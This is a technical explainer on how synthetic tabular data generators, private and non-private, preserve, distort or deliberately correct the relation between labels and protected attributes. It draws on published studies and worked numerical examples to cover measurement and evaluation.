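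In the 1,000-person example, if the totals of 300 women and 700 men stay fixed and this noise is added to the number of high earners in each group, a typical error of 14 people moves the women's rate by 4.7 percentage points, almost half their true rate of 10%, and the men's by 2.0 points. In a group of 50 people, the same error would move the rate by 28 points. Halving a group's size doubles the error from noise but increases ordinary sampling error by only about 40%. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, accordingly treats systemic bias as one of the technique's hazards.

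Laplace noise is zero on average, so at first it makes the gap unreliable without pushing it in either direction. The push comes from what the generator does next. Some noisy counts are negative, and PrivBayes replaces those with zero before it rescales the table. A cell with a true count of c then has an average of

c + e^(−εc) / (2ε)

At ε = 0.1, clipping negative counts adds five people on average to an empty cell and practically none to a cell of 220. This bias becomes serious when the table is finely divided. Suppose the generator counts sex, income and occupation together, and the people in each of the four cells of sex and income are spread evenly over 30 occupations, so that each occupation has one high-earning woman. Clipping then raises the average number of high-earning women from 30 to 166, and that of high-earning men from 220 to 292. The two low-earning cells grow much less.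 After rescaling, about 33% of women and 36% of men have high incomes. The gap between these rates falls from 21.4 points to 3, and women's share of the records rises from 30% to 38%.

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) observed this levelling in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, where they compared PrivBayes with two private GANs, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN, on Adult and on records of hospital stays in Texas. As the privacy budget fell, PrivBayes made the group sizes more equal, which they called a Robin Hood effect and attributed to the clipping. PATE-GAN made the sizes less equal, which they called a Matthew effect. It generated almost no records of the smaller sex when that sex made up less than 10% of the Adult records or 25% of the Texas records, except at the tightest budget. DP-WGAN kept the group sizes roughly right at budgets above 0.1, but below that they looked random.

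Their data preparation also gave a clean test of whether a generator creates a disparity. They resampled the records until exactly half of each sex had the positive label, so the real parity gap and the mutual information between sex and label were both zero. DP-WGAN and PrivBayes mostly kept the mutual information near zero. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN introduced a clear link between sex and label that was absent from the resampled data.

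Ganev and colleagues repeated the test for combinations of age, sex and race, which were actually related to the label. PrivBayes weakened the relation as privacy tightened, whereas PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1 made it stronger than it was without noise. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on the smaller sex. This happened whether the generator had produced too few of its members or too many, since extra records that come from noise are of little use to a group.

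Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, examined the cells formed by combining label and protected attribute. They tested four private synthesizers on Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, with ten tables at each of eight privacy budgets from ε = 1 to 8. Three of the synthesizers (two GANs and an older method, MWEM) often shrank the smallest of the four cells. The fourth, MST, reproduced that cell's share almost exactly. Changing the budget within this range made little difference, and results varied more among tables generated at the same ε than the averages varied across budgets.

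The shrinkage coincided with less fair classifiers. Logistic regressions trained on the three synthesizers' data had, on average, larger gaps between groups in true and false positive rates than models trained on real data. On ACSIncome, the gaps nearly doubled. With MST, they did not grow. This association does not prove that the lost records caused the unfairness, because classifiers trained on the three synthesizers' data were also less accurate, and the synthesizers may have distorted much else in the data.

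Their remedy, multi-label undersampling, is more direct evidence. Before fitting the synthesizer, it randomly discards records from the three larger cells until all four are the size of the smallest. The synthetic tables then had smallest cells closer to 25%, and the classifiers' error rates differed less between groups, with almost no loss in F1 score. But the method would keep only 120 people from the 1,000-person example, 30 per cell, and about 14% of Adult's records. It also changes the target by giving both groups a rate of 50%, which removes inherited disparity along with the introduced kind. And it complicates the privacy guarantee, because removing one person from the smallest cell makes the method drop someone from each of the others too. One person can therefore change the synthesizer's input by four records, while the stated ε covers a change of one. Angelozzi and Arcolezi have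 since compared a range of corrections for classifiers trained on private synthetic data.

### Unequal accuracy in census records

For a realistic test, Andrey and colleagues used American Community Survey records of nearly 490,000 white and Black people in the five most populous states. The label was income level, and sex and race together defined four groups. White people outnumbered Black people about ten to one. The researchers split the records ten times into training, validation and test sets, and had each generator produce 500,000 records per split. Within each group, they computed the total variation distance between the real and synthetic joint distributions of every pair of columns, and averaged the results.

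All the generators reproduced data about Black people less accurately than data about white people. For AIM at ε = 10, the average distance, multiplied by 100, was 1.95 for white men and 2.12 for white women, but 8.22 for Black men and 8.10 for Black women. MST was less accurate for every group, with distances of 7.57 for white men and 16.05 for Black men.

Missing links in the graph explain this better than noise does. If the graph connects race to only one or two other columns, the synthetic records of Black people will mostly follow the pattern of the whole population, which is largely white. Consistent with this, generators that could represent more complicated distributions tended to be more accurate and less uneven. Noise explains little, because the data included roughly 22,000 Black men, so an error of 14 people in one count would move a rate by less than a tenth of a point. With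 the noise removed altogether, MST's distance for Black men was still 16.04, and AIM's rose to 12.03.

Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, since even two samples from the same distribution differ, and small samples differ more. This accounts for little of the difference, because sampling alone can hardly contribute more than 2.92, the best result for Black men in the whole experiment.

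These distances describe all the columns within a group, not P(Y, A). The closest figures in the study are averages over single columns within each group. For AIM at ε = 10, these were 0.43 for white men and 3.86 for Black men, averaged over ten columns that include income. For a yes-or-no label, the distance within a group is the error in the group's rate, but an average of 3.86 over ten columns is compatible with a label error of anything from 0 to 38.6 points. A generator can also get one cell of label and group right while misrepresenting the rest of that group's data, which explains how MST could reproduce the smallest cell so well for Bullwinkel and colleagues and still do so badly here.

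### Fitting one generator per group

Andrey and colleagues propose a simple remedy of fitting a separate generator to each group. The procedure uses 1% of the privacy budget for a noisy count of each group's members and the other 99% for fitting the generators. Each generator can use the full 99% because each person belongs to only one group. To produce a record, the procedure draws a group according to the noisy counts and then draws the other columns from that group's generator.

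When a separate generator is fitted to each group, the label rate within a group is the distribution of a single column. A generator that reliably reproduces single columns will therefore get P(Y, A), the joint distribution of label and group, right even if it handles pairs of columns badly. The study does not dwell on this consequence, but its single-column results fit it. At ε = 10, fitting separate generators reduced the average single-column distance for Black men from 3.86 to 0.54 with AIM, and from 9.21 to 1.44 with MST.

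The distances for pairs of columns also fell. Each cell of this table gives the result with one generator for everyone, followed by the result with one per group:

| Distance × 100 | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 10 | 1.95 → 1.41 | 2.12 → 1.40 | 8.22 → 4.44 | 8.10 → 4.59 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 5.30 → 3.64 | 5.15 → 3.95 | 14.05 → 6.83 | 13.28 → 7.22 |
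| MST, ε = 10 | 7.57 → 4.84 | 6.96 → 5.10 | 16.05 → 7.80 | 16.34 → 7.13 |

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict income and tested them on real people. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. The next table shows how many points of AUC each group lost when synthetic data replaced real data:

| Loss of AUC × 100 | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
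|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 1.20 → 1.36 | 1.56 → 1.56 | 2.04 → 2.55 | 1.91 → 2.71 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 0.77 → 0.62 | 1.05 → 0.77 | 1.37 → 1.21 | 1.27 → 0.75 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 1.36 → 1.23 | 1.60 → 1.26 | 2.41 → 2.50 | 1.80 → 1.76 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 7.89 → 7.30 | 10.37 → 12.65 | 8.05 → 15.91 | 9.97 → 11.58 |

With AIM at ε = 10, the remedy helped every group, but with MST, the loss for Black men nearly doubled, even though their synthetic records had become twice as accurate by the distance measure. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models may have missed relations that matter for predicting income and that a model of the whole population captures better. The distance measure averages over all pairs of columns, so it gives no extra weight to the few pairs that a classifier depends on.

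Tight privacy is the other case in which fitting a separate generator to each group did harm. Each generator has to estimate even the relations that are the same for everyone from one group's records alone, and the noise added for privacy is larger relative to a smaller group. At ε = 1, fitting AIM separately increased the loss of AUC for both Black groups. Their distances for pairs of columns still fell slightly, but their distances for three or four columns rose. For Black men, the four-column distance rose from 29.62 to 31.83.

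The budget split also depends on having a large dataset. At ε = 1, spending 1% on the group counts gives them an error of about 141 people. That hardly matters among hundreds of thousands of records, but it would be almost half of the 300 women in the small example.

### Generators without privacy noise

Generators with no privacy guarantee can also make classifiers less fair. Guimarães (2025), in *Fairness Assessment and Mitigation in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, a master's thesis at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, tested six of them: CTGAN, CTABGAN+, TVAE, TabDDPM, RealTabFormer (a transformer) and ARF (based on random forests). The four datasets were Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset of 1,000 people and a Portuguese bank's marketing records.

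Guimarães used more than 40 days of GPU time to tune the generators before comparing them, so that poor settings would not decide the outcome. Guimarães then trained the same type of classifier on real and on synthetic records and tested it on records of real people. Most of the generators notably increased unfairness on at least one of two measures, the parity gap in predictions and the violation of equalised odds. The increases ranged from modest to substantial. This test is lenient because only one measure has to get worse, but the thesis describes the increase as systematic.

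The thesis also compared individual columns. On Adult, CTGAN matched the sex and income columns almost perfectly, with Jensen–Shannon divergences (a symmetric measure based on KL divergence) of 0.004 and 0.010, but the divergence for native country was 0.543. About 90% of the people in Adult come from the United States, and CTGAN failed to represent many of the 41 other values. Checking only income (the label) and sex (the protected attribute) would have missed this loss of small national groups. The survey of data generated by language models audited seven studies of tabular generators, and only two of them evaluated fairness.

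A generator can produce a smaller gap in predictions while reproducing the real data less accurately. Golob and colleagues ran ten generators on Adult and COMPAS without any correction for fairness. On Adult, the average distance between real and synthetic data for pairs of columns was 0.047 for MST and 0.597 for DECAF, a GAN that generates each column from its presumed causes. But the parity gap in predictions on Adult averaged 21.0 points for the marginals-based synthesizers and 16.4 for the GANs. These averages exclude generators whose data was nearly useless for prediction. One private GAN produced such poor data for COMPAS that the classifier made the same prediction for everyone, so there was no parity gap.

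## How to measure and estimate the joint distribution

A model's parity gap can shrink simply because the generator produced poor training data, so the gap is a poor test of the generator. A better test is to measure P(Y, A) directly by comparing two tables, one for the synthetic data and one for the target, that list the share of records with each combination of label and protected attribute. The target may be the real data or a chosen distribution.

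### Cells and rates before distances

It is best to compare the cells first, then the group rates and the gap, and to calculate a distance last, because distances do not show the direction of an error. Here is the 1,000-person example beside three synthetic tables with the same column totals:

| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap (points) | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
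| Real data | 10% | 31.4% | −21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the gap lost | 17.5% | 28.2% | −10.7 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Independence | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| No high-earning women | 0% | 35.7% | −35.7 | 0.060 | 0.035 |

The last two tables have the same KL divergence, although one has no disparity and the other has no high-earning women. The table without high-earning women is the more accurate of the two by total variation distance.

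The KL divergences in this table are KL(Q‖P), from the synthetic data to the real data. In the opposite direction, KL(P‖Q), the last figure would be infinite because the synthetic data is missing a cell. A published KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless you know its direction.

KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the error, so a small value can correspond to a large error. Losing the whole gap gives a KL divergence of 0.035, while losing half of it gives only 0.010. A useful reference point is the KL divergence of a table with the right totals but no relation between label and group.

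### What an average score hides

SDV, a collection of software tools for synthetic data, scores a pair of columns as 1 minus the total variation distance between their real and synthetic joint distributions. For the label and group columns, this checks P(Y, A) directly. But SDV's *Quality Report* runs such a check on every compatible pair and combines the results into one score. A table with 10 columns has 45 pairs, so if a generator halves the gap, the resulting error of 0.045 in the label and group pair adds only 0.001 to the average error.

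An example in the documentation has 55 pairs, and their combined score is averaged with three other scores. If all pairs count equally, the score for the label and group pair makes up 1/220 of the final score. Users concerned about disparities should also check the scores for individual pairs, which are still available.

DataCebo (2026), the company behind SDV, released a version in January whose score ignores pairs with no trend in the real data. This gives the remaining pairs more weight. But if label and group are unrelated in the real data, the score ignores that pair, so a generator could introduce a disparity without lowering the score. PATE-GAN introduced this kind of disparity in the test by Ganev and colleagues.

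Averaging over larger sets of columns dilutes the error further. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes a measure called statistical fidelity, which averages total variation distances over joint distributions of one to five columns. A table with 10 columns has 637 such distributions.

Tuning a generator on an average score can also do harm. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, simulated patient records with five columns and tuned CTGAN on a KL-based score averaged over single columns. The tuned version scored better than the default, but its output lost practically all of the effects of age and treatment on death. They suspect the tuning contributed, because the score did not measure relations between columns.

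*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends calculating fidelity separately for each subgroup, which helps detect groups that a generator reproduces poorly. However, a fidelity score averaged over all of a group's columns can still hide an error in the group's label rate, so that rate needs a separate check.

### More synthetic records do not mean more evidence

The real data is usually a sample, so a synthetic table can match it perfectly and still be wrong about the population. If the 1,000 people are a random sample, the standard error of the gap is

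√(0.10 × 0.90/300 + 0.314 × 0.686/700) = 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the size of the gap therefore runs from 16.6 to 26.3 points, and it stays that wide even if the generator produces a million records.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove this in terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity θ. For real records X and synthetic records S from a generator fitted to X,

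I(X, S)(θ) = I(X)(θ)

The probability of obtaining both the real records X and the synthetic records S is the probability of X multiplied by the probability that the generator produces S given X. Only the first factor depends on θ, because the generator's only information about the population comes from X. Once X is known, S therefore provides no further evidence about θ. S alone contains at most as much information about θ as X does, and may contain much less.

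The theorem does not cover a generator that also draws on other data, as a pretrained language model does. Such a generator may add information, but only if its other data describes the same population.

Statistical software normally treats synthetic records as if they were real, which makes the results look too certain. For a single synthetic table, Decruyenaere and colleagues derive a correction that other statisticians had proposed earlier. It multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 + m/n), where n is the number of real records and m the number of synthetic ones. In the 1,000-person example, the standard errors of the gap are as follows:

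| Synthetic records | Uncorrected (points) | Corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Generating more records reduces chance variation in the synthetic data. If a generator has learned the right distribution, P(Y, A) in 1,000 generated records will differ from that distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.019 on average. With 100,000 records, the average falls to about 0.002. Checking whether a generator is within 0.003 of a target therefore requires tens of thousands of synthetic records.

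The correction is only a minimum. Decruyenaere and colleagues treated the 45,222 complete records in Adult as a population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and generated 5,000 synthetic records from each sample. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the effect of age on income. With Synthpop, a package that fits one column after another, 70.5% of the intervals contained the population value before the correction and 87% after it. With CTGAN, 59% did before and 77% after. The correction assumes that errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the errors of the neural networks they studied shrank more slowly. They did not study parity gaps, but the same problem is likely there because a parity gap is also an estimated relation between a column and the label.

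### Small cells and combined groups

Sampling uncertainty is greatest in the small groups formed by combining protected attributes. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) divides patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over 32 groups and a quarter of each group had high incomes, each group's estimated rate would have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points.

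Real groups are far less even in size. The COMPAS records in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* include 8,254 African-American men but only 15 Native American women and 8 Asian women. Changing one Asian woman's label would shift her group's positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. If none of the eight had the positive label, a true rate as high as 31% would still be plausible at the 95% level. Yet a generator that omitted all eight would add less than 0.001 to the total variation distance.

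A table of group rates should state how many real people each rate is based on. Some false alarms are also likely, because even when a generator reproduces 32 groups perfectly, one or two will usually fall outside a 95% interval by chance.

The medical study aims to evaluate small groups more accurately by generating many synthetic patients for each. The theorem applies here too, so ten thousand synthetic Asian women based on eight real ones provide less evidence than ten thousand real women would. A generator can also use information from Asian men or other women, but this improves the estimate only if the groups are alike in the relevant way.

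### Labels and protected attributes in separate datasets

Sometimes no dataset contains both the label and the protected attribute. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains that US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Regulators have instead estimated race from surnames and addresses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

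Suppose a bank knows its customers' occupations and incomes, and a census gives occupation and sex. In the 1,000-person example, the bank would know that 193 of the 410 managers and 57 of the 590 clerks have high incomes. The census would show that 60 of the managers and 240 of the clerks are women. Neither dataset shows how many of the high earners in each occupation are women. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 60 among the managers and from 0 to 57 among the clerks.

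The shared column narrows the possibilities. There are at most 117 high-earning women, whereas the totals alone allow 250. But the gap could still be anything from −35.7 to +20 points. In general, the Fréchet bounds apply separately to each value z of the shared column:

max(0, P(Y=1 | z) + P(a | z) − 1) ≤ P(Y=1, a | z) ≤ min(P(Y=1 | z), P(a | z))

Multiplying these bounds by P(z) and summing over z gives the bounds on P(Y=1, a). Kallus and colleagues derive the corresponding bounds on the gap in decisions between two groups and show that they are the tightest possible. The gap has a single possible value only if, for almost every value of the shared column, either all people with that value belong to the same group or all have the same outcome. Otherwise, the gap remains uncertain even when both datasets cover the whole population.

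Assuming that label and group are independent given the shared column gives a single answer. In the example, this assumption has the same effect as the missing link between sex and income in the earlier generator, and shrinks the gap from 21.4 points to 11.2. Checking the combined table against the two datasets would not reveal the error, because the table matches both exactly.

Kallus and colleagues applied their bounds to 14,903 US mortgage applications after setting aside the race labels. They used county, income or both as the shared columns. Every interval for the gap in approval rates contained the true value, but all were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Bounds are more useful when the shared columns are more informative. In a second case, on dosing of the blood thinner warfarin, the shared columns were genetic variants closely related to both ethnicity and the right dose. These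 bounds were narrow enough to show that the dosing algorithm correctly recommended a high dose to Asian patients less often than to others.

### Three estimators and eighteen test sets

Ramineni and colleagues tested how well the independence assumption works on real data. They wanted to build synthetic datasets for auditing a classifier when the auditor has no complete records. They held out 30% of each of the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets as a real test set, then split the columns of the rest into two datasets that shared a single column. One had the protected attributes and a few other personal details, and the other had the label and the remaining features.

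They compared three estimators of the full joint distribution:

- **Independence given overlap** draws a value of the shared column from the average of its distributions in the two datasets. It then draws the other columns of each dataset separately, given that value.
- **Marginal preservation** keeps the distribution of one dataset unchanged and draws the columns of the other given the shared value.
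- **Latent naive Bayes** assumes that every record belongs to a hidden category and that all the columns are independent within a category. An algorithm alternates between estimating the categories and estimating the distributions within them.

With two choices of shared column for each of the three datasets, this made eighteen synthetic test sets. They are less varied than the number suggests because independence given overlap and marginal preservation were the same model in these tests, so any differences between their results are due to chance. The two models were the same because both halves of each dataset came from the same people, which gave the shared column the same distribution in each half.

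The comparison also included CTGAN, trained on the complete data with default settings, and a model that treats all columns as independent. These are the results for Adult when the shared column was relationship, coded as spouse or non-spouse:

| | Single columns | Pairs of columns | KL, race and income | KL, sex and income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence given overlap | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
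| Marginal preservation | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Latent naive Bayes | 0.986 | 0.968 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| CTGAN | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| All columns independent | 0.935 | 0.895 | 0.005 | 0.026 |

The scores for single columns and pairs are averages of 1 minus the total variation distance, so higher is better. CTGAN and the independence model tie at 0.935 on single columns, but their KL divergences for label and group are very different. (The independence model's 0.935 is oddly low. A model that copies each column separately should do well on single columns, and on the other two datasets it did about as well as the three estimators.)

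The independence model has no relation between income and either protected attribute, so its KL divergences of 0.005 for race and 0.026 for sex are roughly what results from losing the disparity completely. The divergence for race is low because only 14% of the people in the dataset are non-white and race is more weakly related to income than sex is. CTGAN's divergence of 0.132 for race is far higher than the independence model's, so its totals for race or income are probably also wrong.

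Against this baseline, the three estimators look less impressive for race. Since KL divergence grows with the square of the error, a value of 0.002 against 0.005 suggests they lost around 60% of the racial gap in the labels. For sex, 0.001 against 0.026 suggests a loss of around 20%. These figures are rough because the published values are rounded and may include errors in the totals. But the difference between race and sex makes sense, because being a spouse is presumably more closely related to sex than to race in these records.

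On COMPAS, the estimators' KL divergences were 0.005 to 0.015 for race and 0.026 to 0.044 for sex, compared with 0.058 and 0.062, respectively, for the independence model and about 0.5 for CTGAN. On the German data, the estimators were not consistently better than the independence model. The German test set has only 300 people, so even a perfect generator would have a KL divergence of about 0.005 on average, which makes it hard to tell a good estimator from a mediocre one on that dataset.

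Ramineni and colleagues then trained a decision tree without the protected attributes and measured its fairness on real and synthetic test data. The next table shows the absolute differences between the two results for Adult, with ranges over the choices of shared column. The ratio is disparate impact, and equal opportunity compares the true positive rates.

| | Race, ratio | Race, true positive gap | Sex, ratio | Sex, true positive gap |
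|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence given overlap, marginal preservation | 0.112–0.144 | 0.005–0.022 | 0.002–0.047 | 0.030–0.071 |
| Latent naive Bayes | 0.063–0.079 | 0.010–0.016 | 0.154–0.162 | 0.134–0.148 |
| CTGAN | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| All columns independent | 0.390 | 0.023 | 0.669 | 0.071 |

Most of the estimates of disparate impact were far more accurate than the independence model's. But latent naive Bayes was off by 13 to 15 points on the sex gap in true positive rates, even though its KL divergence for sex and income was at most 0.002. The independence model was off by only 7 points. That must be about the size of the real gap, since a model with no relations between variables produces almost no gap. An accurate P(Y, A) is therefore not enough to reproduce the gap in true positive rates, which also depends on how the classifier's features relate to label and group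 together.

The match was closest for race on COMPAS, where the best estimates of disparate impact agreed with the real ratio to three decimal places and the worst was off by 0.057. For age on the German data, the estimates were off by 0.170 to 0.218, about the same as CTGAN (0.199) and the independence model (0.195). Only about 57 people in that test set were 25 or younger.

In a follow-up paper, Ramineni and colleagues replaced the independence assumption with bounds. They searched a grid of joint distributions that fit both datasets and calculated the classifier's fairness under each. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no columns, the bounds always contained the true parity gap, but their average width was 57 points. Averaging the gap over these distributions gave a nearly unbiased estimate, with a mean error of −0.2 points. However, the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points,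 so the estimate for any one classifier could be badly wrong.

The bounds were more informative on Adult, reduced to capital gains, marital status and sex. Every possible disparate impact ratio was below the usual threshold of 0.8, so an auditor could conclude that the classifier fell short without knowing the exact ratio. The grid search becomes impossible with more columns, since five yes-or-no columns can already require 10³⁶ combinations. Kallus and colleagues' formula gives the bounds on a parity gap without a search.

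### Auditing with private synthetic data

An auditor who has complete records may not want to keep them, because they could leak. *Quantitative Auditing* proposes that the auditor generate differentially private synthetic data, delete the real records and use the synthetic ones to audit any future model.

The researchers set the total privacy budget at ε = 1. Their synthesizer measured every one-way marginal and, as MST does, the pairs of columns in a tree. It chose the tree with the highest total mutual information. They did not require the tree to include the pair of label and protected attribute, although they report that adding this pair would have made the results more accurate.

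The study generated 100 synthetic datasets for each test and ran existing classifiers on them, with sex as the protected attribute. A random forest had a parity gap of 19.3 points on the real Adult records and 1.1 points on the synthetic ones. For a nearest-neighbour model, the gaps were 17.2 and 0.5 points. An auditor who had only the synthetic data would have concluded that both models treated women and men almost equally. The study does not report P(Y, A), so the synthesizer may have lost the relation between sex and income, the relations between sex and the models' features, or both.

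The study nevertheless describes the synthetic data as a good approximation, because the differences averaged less than 0.1 over six fairness measures. These included the three rates that demographic parity and equalised odds compare, as well as overall accuracy and the accuracy of positive and of negative predictions. But 0.1 is about as large as the disparities themselves. The last column below shows the average error of an auditor who reported zero disparity on every measure without looking at any data:

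| | Average error with synthetic data | Average error when reporting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The synthetic data was only slightly better than this in every case. The error on the diabetes data, which has about 100,000 patients, was very small mostly because the real disparities were small.

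## Whether to reproduce the real joint distribution or replace it

People use "preserving fairness" for two different aims. In reproduction, the generator copies the real relation between label and group and adds no disparity of its own. In correction, it produces a different relation because the real one is thought to be unjust or mistaken. A synthetic table that achieves one aim will usually fail at the other.

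Andrey and colleagues favour reproducing the real joint distribution. They assume the real data is sound and leave it to whoever later trains a model to choose a learning algorithm that enforces demographic parity. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, favour correcting the distribution so that algorithms learn from "the worlds that we strive to live in" instead of historical ones.

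### The candidate targets

Correction requires a choice of table. Here are the main candidates for the 1,000-person example, with the real table first:

| Target | High-earning women | Low-earning women | High-earning men | Low-earning men | Women's rate | Men's rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real table | 30 | 270 | 220 | 480 | 10% | 31.4% | 25% |
| Independence, same column totals | 75 | 225 | 175 | 525 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
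| Equal group sizes, real rates | 50 | 450 | 157 | 343 | 10% | 31.4% | 20.7% |
| Equal group sizes, equal rates | 125 | 375 | 125 | 375 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal cells | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Independence with the same column totals is the target of reweighing, a method described by Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Reweighing gives every record in a cell the weight

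w(y, a) = P(y)P(a) / P(y, a)

The weight for high-earning women is 0.25 × 0.3 / 0.03, or 2.5, so each of the 30 counts as two and a half people in training. The weights are 0.83 for low-earning women, 0.80 for high-earning men and 1.09 for low-earning men. Nobody's label changes, and the weights still add up to 1,000. Kamiran and Calders want the overall rate of positive labels to stay the same because a positive label often stands for something limited, such as a loan or a university place.

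They also describe a more intrusive way to reach the same table, by changing the labels themselves. In the example, this would relabel 45 women as high earners and 45 men as low earners. A model first ranks everyone by how likely they are to have the positive label, so that the changes fall on borderline cases.

Tiwald and colleagues aimed for roughly this table when they generated a fair version of Adult. Their generator kept the proportions of women and of high earners. It also kept the correlations between pairs of columns close to the real ones, except for the correlation between sex and income, which almost disappeared.

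*Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation* (Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili, 2024) defines the target more generally, as the distribution closest to the real one among all those that satisfy a chosen fairness condition. It leaves the measure of distance open, and different measures can give different targets. If the condition is equal rates and the distance is the KL divergence from the real data to the target, the closest table makes earnings and sex independent and keeps the same column totals. If the distance is total variation, the closest table replaces 60 high-earning men with high-earning women, which gives 90 high-earning women, 270 low-earning women, 160 high-earning men and 480 low-earning men. Both groups again have a rate of 25%, but there are now 360 women, and the total variation distance from the real table is 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the independent table.

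Equalizing group sizes while keeping the real rates corrects only representation. Each woman gets a weight of 1.67 and each man 0.71, and the gap stays at 21.4 points. The overall rate falls because women, who have the lower rate, now make up a larger share of the data. This target makes sense if the survey reached too few women, since it may then describe the population better than the real table does. The diffusion method by Yang and colleagues equalizes both group sizes and rates by default.

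The equal-cells target is the most drastic of these. It doubles the share of high earners, so a model trained on it will tend to predict too many high incomes unless someone adjusts its threshold. It also gives each high-earning woman a weight of 8.3, so the 250 high-earning women in the target represent only 30 real people.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, use equal cells to simulate algorithmic reparation, which aims to redress past harm and treats the "ground truth" in data shaped by discrimination as doubtful. Reparation can also mean giving a marginalised group more than an equal share, or abandoning the automated system, so equal cells are a fairly modest version of it. Wyllie and colleagues warn that no distribution can neutrally determine the best mixture of groups for a task, and they adopted equal quotas as a simplification. They describe their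 results as measuring fairness rather than justice.

### What the label is supposed to measure

Whether to copy the real joint distribution depends partly on how the recorded label relates to what people care about, which Yeom and Tschantz (2018) call the construct in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. A judge may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records only show arrests. A university wants students who will do well, but may have to rely on whether past students graduated within six years.

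Yeom and Tschantz compare two assumptions about the construct, which they call worldviews and take from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). "What you see is what you get" assumes that the recorded label matches the construct. "We're all equal" assumes that the construct does not differ between groups. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two worldviews contradict each other if the recorded labels differ between groups.

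Yeom and Tschantz object to disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in the construct. Under "we're all equal", the construct has no gap, so the predictions should have none either, and the appropriate test is demographic parity. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate, so a gap in the labels can justify a gap in predictions, and they argue for equalised odds. The same reasoning applied to a synthetic dataset supports making labels independent of protected attributes in the first case and reproducing the real joint distribution in the second.

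The recorded data alone cannot show which worldview is right. Suppose the police rearrest 30% of the defendants in one group and 20% in another. If 40% of each group reoffend, and the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group but half in the second, the true gap is zero. If instead 60% of the first group and 40% of the second reoffend, and the police catch half in both, the true gap is 20 points, twice the recorded one. In that case, a table with equal rates would be further from the truth than the original.

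Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the dataset. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime. This is a reason to correct labels based on arrests, but it does not show by how much. They think neither worldview is likely to be true in practice and propose intermediate ones, with a parameter for how biased the records are. In the 1,000-person example, an intermediate worldview would give a target between 30 and 75 high-earning women. Someone who attributed half of the gap to biased records would choose 52 or 53.

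Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, also thinks the important disagreement is about worldviews. On this account, the reason for treating groups differently is the assumption that members of one group find it harder to get the same score.

### Labels that are accurate but unjust

One can argue for correction even when the labels have no errors. If the incomes in the example are accurate, women do earn less, and the table with 75 high-earning women describes these people less accurately. The argument for using that table then has to be about how a model ought to treat people.

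The law sometimes forbids decisions based on real differences between groups. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance. Men have had more accidents than women, but in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less. Kamiran and Calders also describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments. If family support is related to ethnicity, using ethnicity would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would still be illegal discrimination.

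The main objection to correction is that it can also erase a difference that matters to the people concerned. In the warfarin case, making the rate of high doses equal across groups in the training labels could teach a model to give some Asian patients too much, because Asian patients need a high dose less often than others. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell generally favour correction, but in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* they raise a similar problem with loans. If a lender enforces demographic parity while one group still has lower salaries, more of that group may receive loans they cannot repay, and the resulting bankruptcies would make the inequality worse.

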